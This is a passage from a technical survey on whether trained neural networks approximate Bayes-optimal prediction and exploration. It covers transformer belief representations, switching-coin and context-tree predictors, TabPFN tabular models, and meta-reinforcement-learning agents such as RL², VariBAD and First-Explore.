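The quantity in square brackets is the information about y that the representation has lost. The last term is the average loss caused by the output stage making poor use of the information that remains. If a probe successfully recovers beliefs from the representation, then little information has been lost. This does not limit the last term, which can be large in an untrained network whose memory happens to store every input.

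Shai and colleagues' transformers also predicted well, so both terms were small. This doesn't show how the transformers computed their predictions. A network could compute its predictions another way and contain a decodable belief as a by-product. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the three-bit source perfectly but has no linear representation of the beliefs, so good prediction doesn't require one. They say they did not directly test whether the trained transformers use their representations to carry out Bayesian updating.

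A direct test would be to change the activations so that the decoded belief moves from, say, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) to (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), and then check whether the network's predictions change as Bayes' rule requires.

### How attention could update a belief

The Bayesian update is sequential because each new belief depends on the one before, but a transformer layer processes all positions at once. It passes information between positions through attention, which computes a weighted average of value vectors from the current and earlier positions. Attention sets the weights by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each of these positions.

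Chedid sets out assumptions under which this average is a posterior mean. Suppose exactly one position is relevant, all are equally likely beforehand, and the query is a noisy copy of the relevant position's key. If all the keys have the same norm and the noise is Gaussian with variance √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, Bayes' rule gives position j a posterior probability proportional to exp(q · kⱼ / √d). These probabilities are the standard attention weights. However, this posterior is over positions in the input, whereas ξ's is over tasks, so an attention layer can fit this description even when the network's predictions are far from ξ's.

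Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied single-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. They found that after attention, but before the rest of the layer, the activations form a different fractal from the one the true beliefs form. It closely matches the fractal produced by a simplified update, which starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each symbol seen so far.

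Under Bayes' rule, a symbol's effect on the belief depends on the other symbols. In the Mess3 example above, a first A raises the probability of the first hidden state by 0.52, and a second A immediately after it raises it by only 0.12. The simplified update instead adds up corrections that don't depend on the other symbols and only fade with distance. The second part of the layer, a small feedforward network that works on each position separately, then turns the result into approximately the correct belief.

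The theory also predicts the attention weights. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other hidden states, a symbol's influence should be multiplied by 1 − 3x with every step into the past. At x = 0.15 that factor is 0.55, and the trained weights followed this pattern almost regardless of which symbols had appeared. When x is above 1/3 the factor is negative, so a symbol's influence should alternate in sign with each step. A single attention head (one set of attention weights) can't do this because its weights are never negative. Transformers with one head performed worse on these sources, and adding a second head removed the problem.

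This evidence is stronger than a probe result because the theory correctly predicted the weights and a failure of the architecture, but it covers only one layer and one family of sources. The simplified update closely matched the fractal after attention when each hidden state emitted its own symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and deviations grew gradually outside that range. Piotrowski and colleagues didn't fully work out what the feedforward network computes.

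*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) used larger transformers, with about 2.7 million weights, and gave them a new problem in every sequence. In one task, each sequence used a new one-to-one mapping from 20 inputs to 20 outputs. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, far too many to memorise. After n pairs, the ideal prediction for a new input is uniform over the 20 − n unused outputs. In another task, each sequence began with the parameters of a new five-state hidden Markov model.

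Agarwal and colleagues compared the entropy of the network's predictions (a measure of how uncertain they are) with the exact value at each position. The average error was 0.003 bits for the codes and 0.000075 bits for the hidden Markov models. Two different distributions can have the same entropy, so they also checked the KL divergence, which was below 0.001 nats in both cases. They call their work the first empirical proof that neural sequence models can realise exact Bayesian posteriors. Mikulik and colleagues had measured similarly close agreement in LSTMs five years earlier, though on simpler tasks.

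On hidden Markov sequences 2.5 times as long as those in training, the transformer's error rose to 0.029 bits, nearly 400 times its error at the training length. Agarwal and colleagues take the smooth growth of the error as strong evidence that the network had learned an update rule that works at any position, but the size of the increase means that rule can only be approximate. The error is still far below the 0.4 bits of a feedforward network of the same size.

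In Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of architectures, an LSTM matched the transformer on the codes but had an error of 0.41 bits on the hidden Markov models. They conclude that LSTMs can't carry a changing belief forward. That conclusion seems too strong. Shai and colleagues cite work that found the belief geometry of their own sources in recurrent networks. Agarwal and colleagues' task also requires the network to keep using the parameters at the start of the sequence, and the LSTM may have failed at that rather than at carrying a belief forward. Training details also matter a great deal. The transformer in this comparison had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of their best transformer, which was nearly the same size.

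Agarwal and colleagues removed parts of the transformer to find out how it computes its answers. In the code task, removing any single layer increased the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than the others. They also probed for the exact entropy before and after each part of the network. The probe's accuracy improved most across the feedforward parts, so they concluded that these parts do most of the numerical updating while attention mainly routes information. The probe only shows where the entropy becomes easy to read out linearly, so their conclusion is plausible but not established.

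The most informative experiment disabled attention in the top two layers of the hidden Markov transformer during training. The error was 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits at 2.5 times that length. Two networks can therefore both be close to the Bayesian answer on the training distribution but compute it in ways that give different results on longer sequences.

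## Does the match hold for harder prediction problems?

The coins and dice in Mikulik and colleagues' experiments kept the same bias throughout a sequence, so a few counts were enough for an exact prediction. Researchers have since trained networks on sources that still have a known exact solution, but where prediction requires keeping track of much more information. The networks again came very close to the Bayesian answer on average when the test sequences resembled those in training, but some failed badly on longer sequences.

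### Coins that change without warning

Suppose someone tosses a coin and occasionally swaps it for another without telling the predictor. Earlier tosses help to predict the next one only if they came from the current coin. An exact Bayesian predictor therefore has to consider every possible time of the last switch, which means 199 candidates before toss 200. For each candidate, it needs the counts of heads and tails since then and the posterior probability that the last switch happened then.

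The right prediction also depends on a prior over switching times. In 2023, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on two such priors for which exact algorithms exist. The first prior, from an algorithm called Partition Tree Weighting (PTW), puts a probability of 1/2 on a switch exactly halfway through the sequence. If that switch happens, each half has a 1/2 probability of a switch at its own midpoint, and so on down to single tosses. This allows about 2 × 10⁴⁵ ways of dividing 256 tosses among coins.

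PTW doesn't have to list them, because the prior has the same form at every level. For a sequence x that can be halved d times, with halves x₁ and x₂, the mixture probability is

PTW_d(x) = ½ KT(x) + ½ PTW_{d−1}(x₁) PTW_{d−1}(x₂).

KT(x) is the probability that a predictor for a coin whose bias never changes gives to x. After h heads and k tails, this predictor gives heads a probability of (h + ½) / (h + k + 1), as if it had already seen half a head and half a tail. Each new toss affects only one stretch per level, so PTW updates nine numbers per toss for a sequence of 256 tosses.

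Four tosses are enough to show the effect. These are the predicted probabilities of heads when the sequence begins with two heads and a tail:

| Tosses so far | Single-coin predictor | PTW |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| heads | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| heads, heads | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.63 | 0.45 |

After two heads, PTW assigns a lower probability to a third because it has reached the midpoint, where a switch is most likely. The tail that follows raises the posterior probability of a switch at the midpoint from 45% to 71%, so PTW favours tails for the last toss, while the single-coin predictor still favours heads.

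The second prior, LIN, allows a switch after any toss. After the current coin has produced m tosses, the probability of a switch is 1/(2m), so a switch becomes less likely the longer a coin has been in use. The exact algorithm for LIN takes time proportional to the square of the sequence length.

Genewein and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added memory stack, and transformers, all on sequences of 256 tosses. They trained each design from ten random starting points and tested it on 10,000 new sequences. On LIN data, every network matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly in every run. On PTW data, the best run of each design came close to the optimum, though the plain recurrent network had a slightly larger error. Some designs reached this level more reliably than others. In their 2026 review, Genewein and colleagues put the differences in total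 regret at around 0.01 nats per sequence. Even if the coin never changed, the exact predictor would have about 2.5 nats of regret over 256 tosses from not knowing the coin's bias.

### Training under one prior and testing under another

The Bayesian account predicts that a network trained on data from one prior will do worse on data from a different prior, just as the exact algorithm does, because the prior it absorbed describes the new data badly. The 2026 review reports this pattern for networks trained on PTW data and tested on LIN data.

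The 2023 experiments also included a third source, which draws the length of each segment between switches uniformly from 1 to 256. Networks trained on LIN data scored almost the same on this source as the exact LIN algorithm. Networks trained on PTW data did slightly better than exact PTW, and those that had matched PTW most closely in training seemed to have the smallest advantage. Their errors in approximating PTW happened to help on this source, which PTW's prior describes poorly. A good score on unfamiliar data is therefore weak evidence that a network is close to ξ.

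Genewein and colleagues had no exact algorithm for this third source. Networks trained directly on it outperformed LIN, the strongest general-purpose baseline available. Meta-training can therefore produce a good predictor for a prior that is easy to sample from but has no known exact solution.

### Sources with a variable memory

In a variable-order Markov source, the probability of the next symbol depends on the most recent symbols, and how many of them matter depends on what they are. For example, a source might produce a 1 with probability 0.9 whenever the last symbol was 0. If the last symbol was 1, the symbol before that also matters, and the probability of another 1 is 0.2 after 01 and 0.6 after 11. We can draw these rules as a binary tree with one leaf for each context (0, 01 and 11).

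Grau-Moya and colleagues generated such trees at random. They started with a single leaf, which is equivalent to a plain coin with no memory. Each leaf then stayed or split into two longer contexts with equal probability, up to a maximum context length of 24 symbols. They gave each final leaf its own random bias. The number of possible trees has almost three million digits.

The exact predictor for this prior is Context Tree Weighting (CTW). If s is a context and P(s) is the probability that CTW gives to all the symbols that followed s, then

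P(s) = ½ KT(s) + ½ P(0s) P(1s).

Here KT(s) is the single-coin probability of those same symbols, and 0s and 1s are the contexts that extend s one symbol further back. The formula has the same form as PTW's because Veness and his co-authors adapted PTW from CTW, dividing the sequence by time instead of by what came before each symbol.

On the sequence 01010101, with contexts of at most one symbol and an imaginary 0 before the start, CTW mixes two predictors with equal prior weight. The predictor without memory counts four 0s and four 1s and gives the sequence a probability of about 0.0011. The other predictor uses the previous symbol. Counting the imaginary 0, a 1 followed a 0 four times out of five, and a 0 always followed a 1, so this predictor gives the sequence a probability of about 0.0085, eight times as high. The posterior probability of memory is therefore 8/9. For the next symbol,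 the memoryless predictor gives 0 a probability of 1/2 and the other gives it 7/8, so CTW predicts 0 with probability 5/6.

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols. Larger networks did better in every design. The large transformer (six layers) matched CTW's average regret over 6,000 test sequences, and the large LSTM (three layers of 128 units) came close. Plain recurrent networks and those with an added memory tape did worst.

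The average gives a lot of weight to easy cases. Half of the random trees are plain coins, and about 70% have contexts of at most two symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore also broke the results down by tree depth and context length. Small networks predicted well only for shallow trees and short contexts. The larger networks did much better on harder cases, although they still had difficulty with contexts of intermediate length. Contexts of 11 or more symbols were too rare for reliable conclusions.

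### What an average says about one sequence

Matching ξ's average regret is stronger evidence here than it was for the bandits, because the network's average regret exceeds ξ's by D(ξ ‖ π), which is zero only when π = ξ. A very small gap therefore means the network's predictions are close to ξ's on most sequences that training could produce.

Pinsker's inequality makes this precise. Suppose someone sees one sequence, generated with equal probability by ξ or the network, and has to guess which generated it. If the divergence is 0.01 nats, no method of guessing can be right more than 53.5% of the time.

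But the same average allows large errors on rare sequences. A network could match ξ almost perfectly on 999 sequences in 1,000 and give the remaining one a probability about 22,000 times too low. The extra loss of 10 nats on that sequence would add only 0.01 nats to the average. If the failures affected one sequence in a million, a test on 10,000 sequences would have a 99% chance of missing them all. The network can also predict some individual sequences better than ξ does, though not on average.

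The exact algorithms have a guarantee that holds for every sequence, even one chosen by an adversary. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) proves that, for any set of resets that PTW's prior allows, PTW's loss is at most a fixed number of bits higher than that of a predictor told where to reset its counts. For a single reset at the midpoint of 256 tosses, the limit is 3 bits. This limit follows from the prior weight of that division, 1/8, in the same way as the general bound on the mixture's regret.

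Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the trained networks have no comparable guarantee. In plots of individual sequences, the network's predictions lie almost on top of the exact ones, which is encouraging, but the plots cover only a few examples. Bounding the worst case would require analysing the network itself or deliberately searching for sequences on which it fails.

### Sequences longer than those in training

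Grau-Moya and colleagues also ran their networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. CTW was unaffected, since its formula applies at any length. LSTMs got somewhat worse. Transformers of every size got worse quickly after symbol 256, and their regret was often about ten times that of the other networks.

This test isolates the effect of sequence length because a random tree generates symbol 1,000 in the same way as symbol 100. The large transformer was the best predictor at the training length, but it had not learned a rule that also worked on longer sequences.

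Genewein and colleagues suggest in their review that positional encodings, the signals that mark each symbol's place in the sequence, are the likely cause of the transformer's poor predictions after symbol 256. Beyond that point, the transformer received signals that had never occurred in training. This may be only part of the explanation, because the transformer in the 2023 coin experiments also predicted poorly after toss 256, even though it used a different encoding based on the distance between symbols.

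The coin experiments are harder to interpret because PTW's prior depends on sequence length. The most likely switch is after toss 128 in a sequence of 256 tosses, but after toss 256 in a sequence of 512. Even a network that perfectly learned the prior for the shorter length would therefore have the wrong prior for the longer one. On one test sequence of 512 tosses without any switch, an LSTM's predictions were worst relative to PTW's around tosses 128 and 384. It seems to have restarted its learned pattern of switch times halfway through. LSTMs, with or without a stack, performed better than the other designs on sequences of up to 4,096 tosses, but every design got worse as the sequences got longer.

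### Prior-data fitted networks

For many problems, statisticians can write down a prior and simulate data from it but can't calculate the posterior. Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs), which Müller, Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, apply meta-training to these problems. The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which uses tables of data to make predictions, such as whether a borrower will default given their income, age and past debts.

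Each training task is a synthetic table. A program draws a random rule that links the columns, uses it to generate rows, and hides the target value in some of them. The network receives the complete rows as context and predicts the hidden values, so it is trained to approximate the posterior prediction under the prior set by the program. According to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the original TabPFN drew its rules from a mix of random cause-and-effect models and random neural networks. To use the trained network on a real table, an analyst supplies the labelled rows and the new rows together.

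The range of tables TabPFN can handle has grown quickly. The figures below come from *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) and from reports by TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, including *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), *TabPFN-3* (2026) and *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Parameters are the weights in the version that predicts categories.

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
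| TabPFN (2023) | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 (2025) | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 (November 2025) | 50,000 at release | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000 | 200 at full length | 53 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

For decades, gradient-boosted trees were the usual choice for such data. They add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. In Prior Labs' own tests, models from the TabPFN-3.5 family ranked first on seven benchmarks. On TabArena, a standard collection of 51 datasets, the strongest variant beat the best conventional method in 96% of comparisons and the best rival pretrained model in 57%. TabPFN-3.5 also ranked first of 52 methods on ScoringBench, which evaluates the whole predicted distribution instead of a single best guess. The ScoringBench result is the most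 relevant here because a posterior prediction is a distribution.

TabPFN-3.5 is weakest mostly on tables whose rows were not produced independently by one fixed rule. Carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did best on very large tables and when the test rows came from a later period or from a group missing from the training rows, such as a new hospital. Prior Labs notes that size explains part of the gap, because many of the tables split by time are large. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best competitors on both time and group splits.

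Results from other researchers are more mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored 0.792 on MIMIC, a database of hospital patients, compared with 0.819 for XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees. On eICU, a similar database, the scores were 0.759 and 0.792. TabPFN-3 had the higher average on some of the other datasets, including diabetes and heart disease, but the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. Using only half of its 24 layers changed its score by at most 0.003 on any of the eight datasets.

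None of these benchmarks measures how closely TabPFN approximates ξ. TabPFN's prior is too complicated to allow an exact calculation of ξ, and real tables don't come from that prior. A benchmark score therefore depends on the quality of both the prior and the approximation, and errors in one can offset errors in the other, as happened with the coin networks trained on PTW data.

The prior clearly matters. Prior Labs found that further training on real tables improved TabPFN-2.5, and for TabPFN-3.5 it adjusted the synthetic prior towards kinds of table on which earlier models had performed poorly. The approximation also seems to be imperfect. TabPFN-3 averages its predictions over several reordered and rescaled copies of each table. Some of the benefit may come from the rescaling, but if the prior treats all column orders alike, a network that computed ξ exactly would make the same prediction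 for every order, so averaging over orders wouldn't improve the prediction.

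## Can meta-trained agents learn to explore optimally?

Most of the networks discussed so far only made predictions. Training on total reward should in principle produce a network that also explores as a Bayes-optimal agent would. Trained agents come close to optimal exploration on small problems, but fail on some surprisingly simple ones. They fail because the reward signal can discourage exploration before the agent has learned to use what it finds.

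### Planning over beliefs

The usual model of a task in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process. The environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and gives a reward r, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. An agent that knows these probabilities doesn't need to explore and can plan ahead. In meta-learning, each task τ has its own probabilities, τ(s′, r | s, a), and the agent doesn't know which task it faces.

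The Bayesian solution makes the agent's uncertainty part of the state. Let b be the belief, the posterior over tasks given everything the agent has seen. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, call the pair (s, b) a hyper-state. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process is the decision problem whose states are these pairs. It works as follows:

P(s′, r | s, b, a) = Σ b(τ) τ(s′, r | s, a),

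b′(τ) = b(τ) τ(s′, r | s, a) / P(s′, r | s, b, a).

The first line is the mixture's posterior prediction, with the action as an extra input. The second is Bayes' rule, which fixes the new belief b′ once the agent has seen s′ and r. The larger problem has no unknown probabilities left, so ordinary planning applies to it. If V_n(s, b) is the highest expected total reward with n steps to go, and V_0 = 0, then

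V_n(s, b) = maxₐ Σ P(s′, r | s, b, a) [r + V_{n−1}(s′, b′)],

where the sum runs over all possible new states and rewards. This is the Bellman equation for the problem, and a Bayes-optimal agent always takes the action that achieves the maximum.

The equation contains no bonus for information, so an observation is valuable only if it changes b′ in a way that allows better decisions later. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that optimal exploration therefore ignores uncertainty about irrelevant parts of the environment.

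Duan and colleagues trace the idea to Feldbaum's 1960 dual control theory, in which a controller steers both the state and its own estimate of the state. Feldbaum noted that dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, would usually be impractical for such problems. Even a bandit with five arms and 100 pulls has about 47 trillion possible combinations of success and failure counts. The Gittins index avoids this kind of enumeration when the arms are independent, but most problems have no such shortcut.

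### A two-pull example

Suppose an agent has two pulls. Arm A always gives a reward of 0.55. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with a fixed but unknown probability and otherwise gives 0, and the prior over that probability is uniform between 0 and 1.

B's expected payout on the first pull is 0.5, which is less than A's. But if B pays, its posterior success rate rises to 2/3 and the agent should pull it again. If B doesn't pay, its rate falls to 1/3 and the agent should switch to A. Trying B first therefore earns

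0.5 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.108,

compared with 1.100 for pulling A twice.

Thompson sampling draws one possible success rate for B from the posterior and acts as if that rate were correct. On the first pull it chooses B whenever the sampled rate is above 0.55, which happens 45% of the time. After a success on B it chooses B again 70% of the time, and after a failure 20% of the time.

| Strategy | First pull | Second pull | Total |
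|---|---|---|---|
| A twice | 0.550 | 0.550 | 1.100 |
| B first, then the better arm | 0.500 | 0.608 | 1.108 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.528 | 0.546 | 1.074 |

Thompson sampling does worst here because its choices are random even when the better action is clear. It also ignores how many pulls are left, so it sometimes tries B on the last pull, when the result can't inform any later choice. An agent that knew B's true rate would earn 1.30 on average. The Bayes-optimal agent has a regret of about 0.19 because it doesn't know that rate.

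The best first pull depends on how many pulls are left. With one left, B is worth choosing only if A gives a reward below 0.5. This threshold rises to 0.556 with two pulls left and 0.591 with three. Discounting lowers the threshold. If the agent values the second reward at less than 6/7 of the first, it should pull A both times.

### Training on total reward

A common way to train an agent is to let it play many episodes, add up the reward in each, and make the actions in high-scoring episodes more probable. Suppose the agent already makes the right second choice. Episodes that start with B then average 1.108 and those that start with A average 1.100, so training makes B more probable as the first pull. If training counted only the first pull's own reward when adjusting that pull, it would favour A.

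However, the signal is weak, because the advantage of starting with B is only 0.008, while the total reward of an episode that starts with B has a standard deviation of 0.65. It would take about 24,000 such episodes for the advantage to reach twice the standard error of the average.

A deeper difference from prediction is that the training data depend on the network's current policy, its rule for choosing actions, whereas a predictor trains on sequences from ξ that its outputs don't affect. Ortega and colleagues explain that the optimal policy isn't available to generate the data, so training has to improve the policy while learning from its results. They suggest starting with random actions and gradually making the choices more deterministic, so that the network can estimate an action's value before abandoning it.

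They also give a simpler recipe for training a Thompson sampler. Each training task needs an expert that knows the task and acts optimally. The network learns to predict the expert's next action by minimizing log-loss, then acts by sampling from its predictions. Even with perfect training, the resulting agent differs from one trained perfectly on reward. In the two-pull example, the expert chooses B in 45% of tasks, so the perfectly trained network first chooses B with probability 0.45 and earns 1.074.

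### Recurrent networks on bandits

Duan and colleagues' method, RL², trains a recurrent network to maximise total reward. Any representation of the belief has to form in the network's memory. For bandits, they used 256 recurrent units and drew each arm's success rate uniformly between 0 and 1. These are average total rewards for four of their nine bandit settings. UCB1 is a standard algorithm that favours arms with a high estimated payout or few pulls so far.

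| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² sometimes beat the Gittins index on bandit problems because the index values were approximate and the index assumes an unlimited number of pulls, whereas RL² was trained for the exact number. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² closed only 88% of the gap between random play and the Gittins index.

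To find out why, the researchers trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins player's choices, and it then performed as well as Gittins. The network could therefore represent a much better policy than reward training had found. In the terms of the earlier proof, the problem here was optimisation rather than realisability. Mikulik and colleagues found near-optimal rewards on small two-armed bandits, which are not a very demanding test of optimisation.

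The same pattern appeared in random decision processes with ten states and five actions. With ten episodes per task, RL² earned 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best conventional algorithm. With 100 episodes, it earned 1,913.7, less than the 1,973.9 earned by an optimistic version of Thompson sampling. Duan and colleagues suggest that longer interactions make the outer training problem harder.

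RL² was also tested on small visual mazes, with two episodes in each maze. When the agent reached the target, it took an average of 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second, so it was using what it had learned about the maze. Occasionally it forgot where the target was and searched again. These numbers come from the best training run, and results varied greatly between training runs with different starting weights.

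Wang and colleagues trained an LSTM on two-armed bandits with 100 pulls. It had lower regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher regret than the Gittins index. They then linked the arms, so that if one gave a reward with probability p, the other did so with probability 1 − p, and each pull gave information about both. Networks trained on linked arms used this information and did better on linked arms than networks trained on independent arms. They did worse on independent arms, as the Bayesian account predicts for an agent with the wrong prior.

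Another of their tasks tests whether an agent will give up immediate reward for information. One arm out of ten pays 5, the other nine pay 1, and the position of the high-paying arm changes with every episode. An eleventh arm pays at most 1, but its payout reveals which arm pays 5. Pulling the eleventh arm earns 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the other ten. But pulling it first and then the best arm four times earns an average total of 20.55, whereas searching the ten arms one by one earns 11 on average over five pulls. The trained network pulled the informative arm once and then went straight to the arm that paid 5.

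### VariBAD's explicit belief

VariBAD, introduced by Zintgraf and colleagues, uses separate networks to infer the task and to choose actions. A recurrent encoder reads the agent's past states, actions and rewards and outputs a distribution over m, a short list of numbers that describes the task. A decoder uses m to predict states and rewards. The policy network receives the current state and the distribution over m, so it can act differently when the task is uncertain.

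The decoder has to predict the whole episode, including steps the encoder hasn't seen. The encoder's output must therefore contain what the past implies about the rest of the task, as a Bayesian belief would. Training never uses the task's identity. After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder, and a single forward pass updates the belief and selects an action. Without the decoder and its loss, the method is roughly RL².

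The first test was a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal. The agent lost 0.1 for each step spent off the goal and gained 1 for each step on it. It returned to the start every 15 steps, and training maximised its reward over four of these 15-step episodes. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically and returns directly to the goal once it has found it. Posterior sampling, the extension of Thompson sampling to these problems, picks one possible goal, walks there, and then picks another, so it crosses the same cells repeatedly.

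In Zintgraf and colleagues' gridworld comparison, the Bayes-optimal agent matched, from the second episode onwards, an agent that knew the goal. VariBAD did so from the third episode, and posterior sampling needed about six episodes. VariBAD's decoder also lowered the predicted chance of reward to zero in cells once the agent had visited them. This is good evidence of near-optimal exploration because the exact solution is known, but the grid is tiny.

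The researchers then used simulated robots that had to discover, for example, whether to run forwards or backwards. VariBAD and RL² both adapted within one episode and performed almost as well as an agent that was told the task, although RL² did worse on one of the robots. PEARL, a method similar to posterior sampling, did not do well until the third episode. An agent loses very little reward while finding out the direction, so these tasks tested fast inference more than exploration that sacrifices reward. The researchers acknowledge that VariBAD has no formal guarantee, and that both its inference and policy could fail on tasks outside the training distribution.

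### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes the largest of these experiments. The Adaptive Agent, or AdA, acts in a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. It sees the world through a first-person camera and receives a description of its goal, but some of the rules may be hidden. For example, bringing a yellow sphere close to a black cube might replace both with a new object. An agent that needs that object has to find the right combination by experiment, and a wrong combination can use up objects it needs.

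During training, AdA had between one and six attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The world reset between attempts, but AdA kept its memory. The basic method was that of RL², with three main changes:

- A transformer replaced the plain recurrent memory, which failed to adapt in this world.
- An automatic curriculum selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent.
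- A smaller trained agent guided the first four billion steps of training. The teacher's transformer had 23 million parameters, and one version of AdA had 265 million. The largest models had over 500 million.

On tasks it hadn't seen in training, AdA tried combinations, found a solution, and then improved it over later attempts. In a study with human players, it adapted on a similar timescale to trained people. Its performance improved with larger networks, longer memory and a richer set of tasks.

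Nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal policy for this world, so comparing AdA with humans doesn't show how close it is to optimal. The curriculum makes this even harder to judge because it changes how often each task appears, and therefore the prior, as the agent improves. If AdA approximates a Bayes-optimal agent, it does so for this shifting selection of tasks rather than for the original pool.

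### When exploration costs reward early

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found a type of problem on which these methods fail badly. In these problems, exploring lowers immediate reward and raises total reward only if the agent then reliably uses what it has found.

The two-pull example has both properties. Suppose the agent tries B first and then picks the better arm for the second pull with probability q. Its expected total is 0.942 + 0.167q. At the start of training its second choice is random, so q is 1/2 and the total is 1.025. Trying B beats pulling A twice only when q is above 0.95.

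Until the agent reaches that level, training on total reward makes it try B less often. It then gets fewer chances to learn what to do after trying B, so q may never rise far enough. The agent can't learn to explore until it can exploit what it finds, which it learns only by exploring. The Bayes-optimal policy still has the highest expected reward, but training can get stuck at the policy that always pulls A.

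Norman and Clune tested this on a bandit with 100 pulls. One arm always paid 0.5. The other arms had unknown average payouts, drawn for each task from a distribution with mean zero. The best strategy was to search for an arm that paid more than 0.5 and then stay with it. RL² earned an average of 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling. Four of the five RL² training runs learned to pull only the safe arm and earned exactly 50.

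When the safe arm gave a reward of 0 instead, RL² explored and did well, even though the available rewards were lower. This is the most convincing part of the evidence because the method stayed the same and only the reward given up by exploring changed.

They found similar failures in two navigation problems. The first was a grid with hidden rewards between −4 and 2, only a third of them positive, where RL² and VariBAD mostly stood still. The second was a 3D maze, where both learned to spin on the spot and earned zero reward in every run.

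Pulling the informative arm in Wang and colleagues' task also meant giving up reward at first, yet their network learned to use it. The difference may be how reliably the agent must use the information before exploring increases its total reward. In their task, an agent that pulls the informative arm and then picks the best arm only 16% of the time does better than one that chooses randomly among the ten other arms on every pull. Random choice succeeds 10% of the time, so the agent has little to learn before exploration becomes worthwhile. Wang and colleagues also rewarded random behaviour early in training and phased this out, which would have kept the informative arm in use. Agents trained with these methods can therefore learn to give up immediate reward to explore, but whether they do depends on how much they gain from exploring and on the details of training.

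### Separating exploration from exploitation

One possible remedy is to reward exploration directly. HyperX, from *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses VariBAD's belief to calculate a bonus for reaching unfamiliar hyper-states, and gradually reduces the bonus to zero. This helps when rewards are rare. Norman and Clune argue that it doesn't remove the problem when exploring itself loses reward, because maximizing total reward still discourages exploration. In four of five HyperX runs on their maze, the agent moved little and earned almost no reward.

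Their own method, First-Explore, trains two policies. The exploit policy tries to maximize reward in one episode, using what earlier exploration found. The explore policy gets credit when its episode helps the exploit policy earn more than before, regardless of how much reward the exploration episode collects. After training, the researchers test different numbers of exploration episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total reward. In the two-pull example, once the agent has learned to use the result of an exploratory pull, they would compare 1.108 for one exploratory pull with 1.100 for none.

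These are the average total rewards on the three problems:

| Method | Bandit with a safe arm | Hidden rewards on a grid | 3D maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | not reported | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | not reported | −0.2 | 0.07 |

The best possible score in the maze is at most 0.64. Norman and Clune left VariBAD and HyperX out of the bandit comparison because they couldn't get either to perform well even when exploring didn't require giving up reward. First-Explore also beat the other methods on the versions of the bandit and the grid without this tradeoff, so some of its advantage must come from something else, perhaps its transformer or its different training algorithm.

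First-Explore doesn't aim directly at the Bayes-optimal policy. It explores for a fixed number of episodes even if it finds an excellent option in the first, and its explore policy looks only one episode ahead, so it may miss a sequence of experiments that is useful only as a whole. Norman and Clune also warn that the explore policy doesn't avoid negative rewards, so a cooking robot trained this way might try dangerous mistakes in a real kitchen. They suggest adding a separate penalty for unsafe actions.

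DREAM, which Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues introduced in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2021), breaks the circular dependence between learning to explore and learning to exploit in a different way. During training, the exploit policy receives only the information about the task's identity that it needs to act well, so it can learn before exploration works. The explore policy then learns to recover that same information from the environment. This method requires task labels during training. Its objective counts only the reward earned after exploration has finished, so DREAM doesn't have to weigh reward lost while exploring against the benefits of exploring, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent does.

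### Language models as explorers

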